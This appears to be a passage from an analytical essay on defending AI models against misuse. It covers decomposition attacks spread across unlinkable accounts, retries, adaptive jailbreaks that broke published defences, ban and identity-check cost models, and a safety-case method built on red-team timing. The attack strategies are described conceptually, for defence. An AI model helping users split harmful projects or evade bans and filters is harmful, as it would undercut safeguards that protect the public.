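Splitting a task is a more practical problem, because it works even if a filter classifies every answer correctly. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes how someone seeking a remote job under a false identity could ask for a cover letter in one conversation and for answers to interview questions in others. Each request is ordinary, and only the user knows what the combined answers are for.

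Glukhov and colleagues describe the extreme case of this idea. If a filter allows even two different answers, such as "yes" and "no", a user could in theory extract any text one binary digit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight digits each, would take 8,000 questions. A filter on the questions would have many chances to detect the attempt, so the attack is unlikely, but its theoretical possibility limits what filters can guarantee.

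An attacker also has to know how to divide the project and combine the answers, and someone with that knowledge may need less help. But a weaker model without safeguards can do some of this work, so the attacker needs the stronger, protected model only for the hard parts.

The natural defence is to look at all of a user's requests together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that this defence is limited when an attacker spreads the requests over accounts that the developer can't connect. Three accounts might belong to one attacker or to three strangers who never share their answers. If the developer's records look identical in both cases, any rule based on them will treat the attacker and the strangers alike.

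The developer can then stop attacks only by blocking legitimate users too. Suppose an attack needs several pieces of help, and the piece that the fewest other people want has 20 legitimate requests for every attack. If the developer can't tell these 21 requests apart, it has to refuse all 20 legitimate ones to be sure of stopping the attack. More generally, if the attacker gets one try at each piece, the lowest success rate the developer can achieve is

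1 − B/D,

where *B* is the number of legitimate requests it is willing to block on average and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Here *D* is 20, so blocking 10 would halve the attacker's chance.

The developer can stop attacks while blocking far fewer legitimate requests if legitimate users have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones. In a replay by Sun and colleagues, stopping every one-try attack meant blocking 0.8% of legitimate requests for the same kinds of help when legitimate users had long-standing accounts, and 17.5% when they also used new accounts.

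Most of that advantage disappears if the attacker can retry without penalty. If an attacker needs three pieces of help and each request has a 30% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all three with one try each is 0.3^3, or 2.7%. With ten independent tries at each piece, the chance is (1 − 0.7^10)^3, or about 92%.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies on synthetic hacking tasks. They allowed each policy to block up to 1% of legitimate requests for the same pieces of help and 0.5% of unrelated requests. On unfamiliar kinds of task, when legitimate requests for the same pieces were common, attackers beat every policy within those limits at least 99% of the time on the first try and always by the second. When such requests were rare, attackers beat the best policy about 40% of the time on the first try and 84% of the time within five tries. The researchers kept only the 262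 of 491 screened tasks that their attacker could split successfully, so the experiment doesn't show how many harmful projects can be divided this way.

The proof assumes that new accounts and retries are free and that the developer has no other evidence of who is behind an account. Developers can change those conditions by checking identities, limiting how fast people can send requests, or making new accounts expensive.

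### Raising the attacker's cost and risk

Defences that look strong against fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero.

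This would not much surprise a security engineer, whose usual aim is to make breaking in so slow, expensive and risky that few people try. Glukhov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own proofs, and recommend treating harmful outputs as a security problem, with tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

Anthropic took this approach with Fable 5. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it study and stop successful jailbreaks, and it admits that this hurts its relations with customers.

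A simple model shows how bans add to an attacker's costs. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2%, and each unsuccessful attempt leads to a ban with probability 5%. The chance that an account succeeds before its ban is then

0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.05) ≈ 3.9%.

The attacker needs about 26 accounts on average, but has about an 18% chance of succeeding with one of the first five.

The bans add the cost of replacing accounts, but the attacker still needs 500 attempts on average. If an attempt costs 10 cents and a new account costs $1, the attacker spends about $76. If identity checks raise the price of a usable account to $200, the total is about $5,200, even though the filters are no better. Halving the success rate or doubling the ban rate would raise the average number of accounts needed to about 51.

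Bans can also put the attacker at personal risk. If each ban carried a 2% chance that the developer would identify the attacker and tell the police, the attacker would have about a one in three chance of being reported before succeeding. With anonymous accounts, that risk might be close to zero.

The model underestimates the attacker's chance of success because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing. An adaptive attacker gets better with practice, and attackers can share what they find. If 1,000 people use a universal jailbreak that cost $5,200 to find, the cost is about $5 per person. How quickly the developer can find and fix a shared jailbreak may therefore matter as much as how hard it was to discover.

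### From red-team hours to expected harm

Making attacks harder helps only if it deters enough people. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which AISI helped to write, sets out a structured argument about whether it does. In the paper, an imaginary developer has to show that its AI assistant doesn't raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a chosen threshold.

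The argument concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It has four main steps:

1. **Measure the effort.** Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how long each success takes.
2. **Add the cost of bans.** The developer doesn't ban red-teamers, because that would interrupt their search. It adds time to their totals whenever a real user would have lost an account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
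3. **Estimate the harm.** An "uplift model" combines the extra time with experts' estimates of how many people would try, how long they would persist, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage a success would do.
4. **Keep checking after release.** Red-teamers continue to search, including for jailbreaks on sale or on social media. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

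The third step estimates the expected harm from the hours of work required. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a weapon, and anyone who finishes the work has a 1% chance of success. With an unprotected model, the work takes 20 days and 40 people finish it, so the expected number of successes is 0.4 a year. Safeguards add 40 days, and only five people persist for the full 60, which reduces the expected number to 0.05. Without the model, the work takes so long that only one person finishes, which gives 0.01. The protected model therefore adds 0.04 expected successes a year, compared with 0.39 for the unprotected one. Multiplying these figures by the damage from each success gives the expected harm the model adds.

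This calculation can also include defences outside the model. For example, work done during AISI's adaptation buffer could lower the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does.

Rapid patching limits what an attacker gains from each jailbreak. The imaginary developer updates its model and filters every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that it has detected, bought or found online. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can make good use of only about three answers a day, because the rest of the time goes on practical work. If every patch works, a project that needs 100 answers would need about 34 different jailbreaks. But if each patch blocks only one wording, the attacker would need only about 34 variations on the same trick.

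Identity checks, by contrast, are meant to make bans last. Red-teamers can't fully test them because they can't legally steal someone's identity, so the developer has to rely on experts to judge how much easier it would be for a criminal to bypass the checks.

The case also allows for a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak that made the protected model behave like an unprotected one. Risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their projects. The developer's one-month deadline was therefore short enough, though this result depends on the example numbers they chose.

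### The weakest assumptions

The estimate of how long people will persist is probably the weakest part. Very few people have tried to build a weapon of mass destruction, so experts have little evidence about when they give up. If 20 people in the example above were willing to work for 60 days instead of five, the protected model would add 0.19 successes a year, nearly five times as many, with the same safeguards and red-team results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concludes that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that more research is needed to relate this to overall risk.

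The limit of three useful answers a day is also doubtful, because someone who finds a working jailbreak could ask 100 questions before the next patch and save the answers. They couldn't ask in advance about every problem that might come up in the lab, so patching would still do some good. But an agent that can carry out many steps by itself might get through most of a hacking project in one night.

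The uplift model also assumes that attempts are independent and happen at a steady rate. A published jailbreak, or news of a successful attack, might persuade many people to try at once. The simulation includes the jailbreak but assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. The whole argument further assumes that the AI model adds serious risk only by helping novices, so expert groups with state backing would need a separate argument.

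Some of these problems have partial remedies. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, earn large rewards for success and own no shares in the developer. The developer can also use cautious estimates where it is unsure. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and that their uplift model is a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They also warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

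Even a well-supported case of this kind would cover only slow harms. It relies on a novice needing weeks or months to cause harm, which gives the developer time to notice a jailbreak and respond. Someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate needs only one output, so the safeguard has to work on the first attempt because a patch the next day comes too late.
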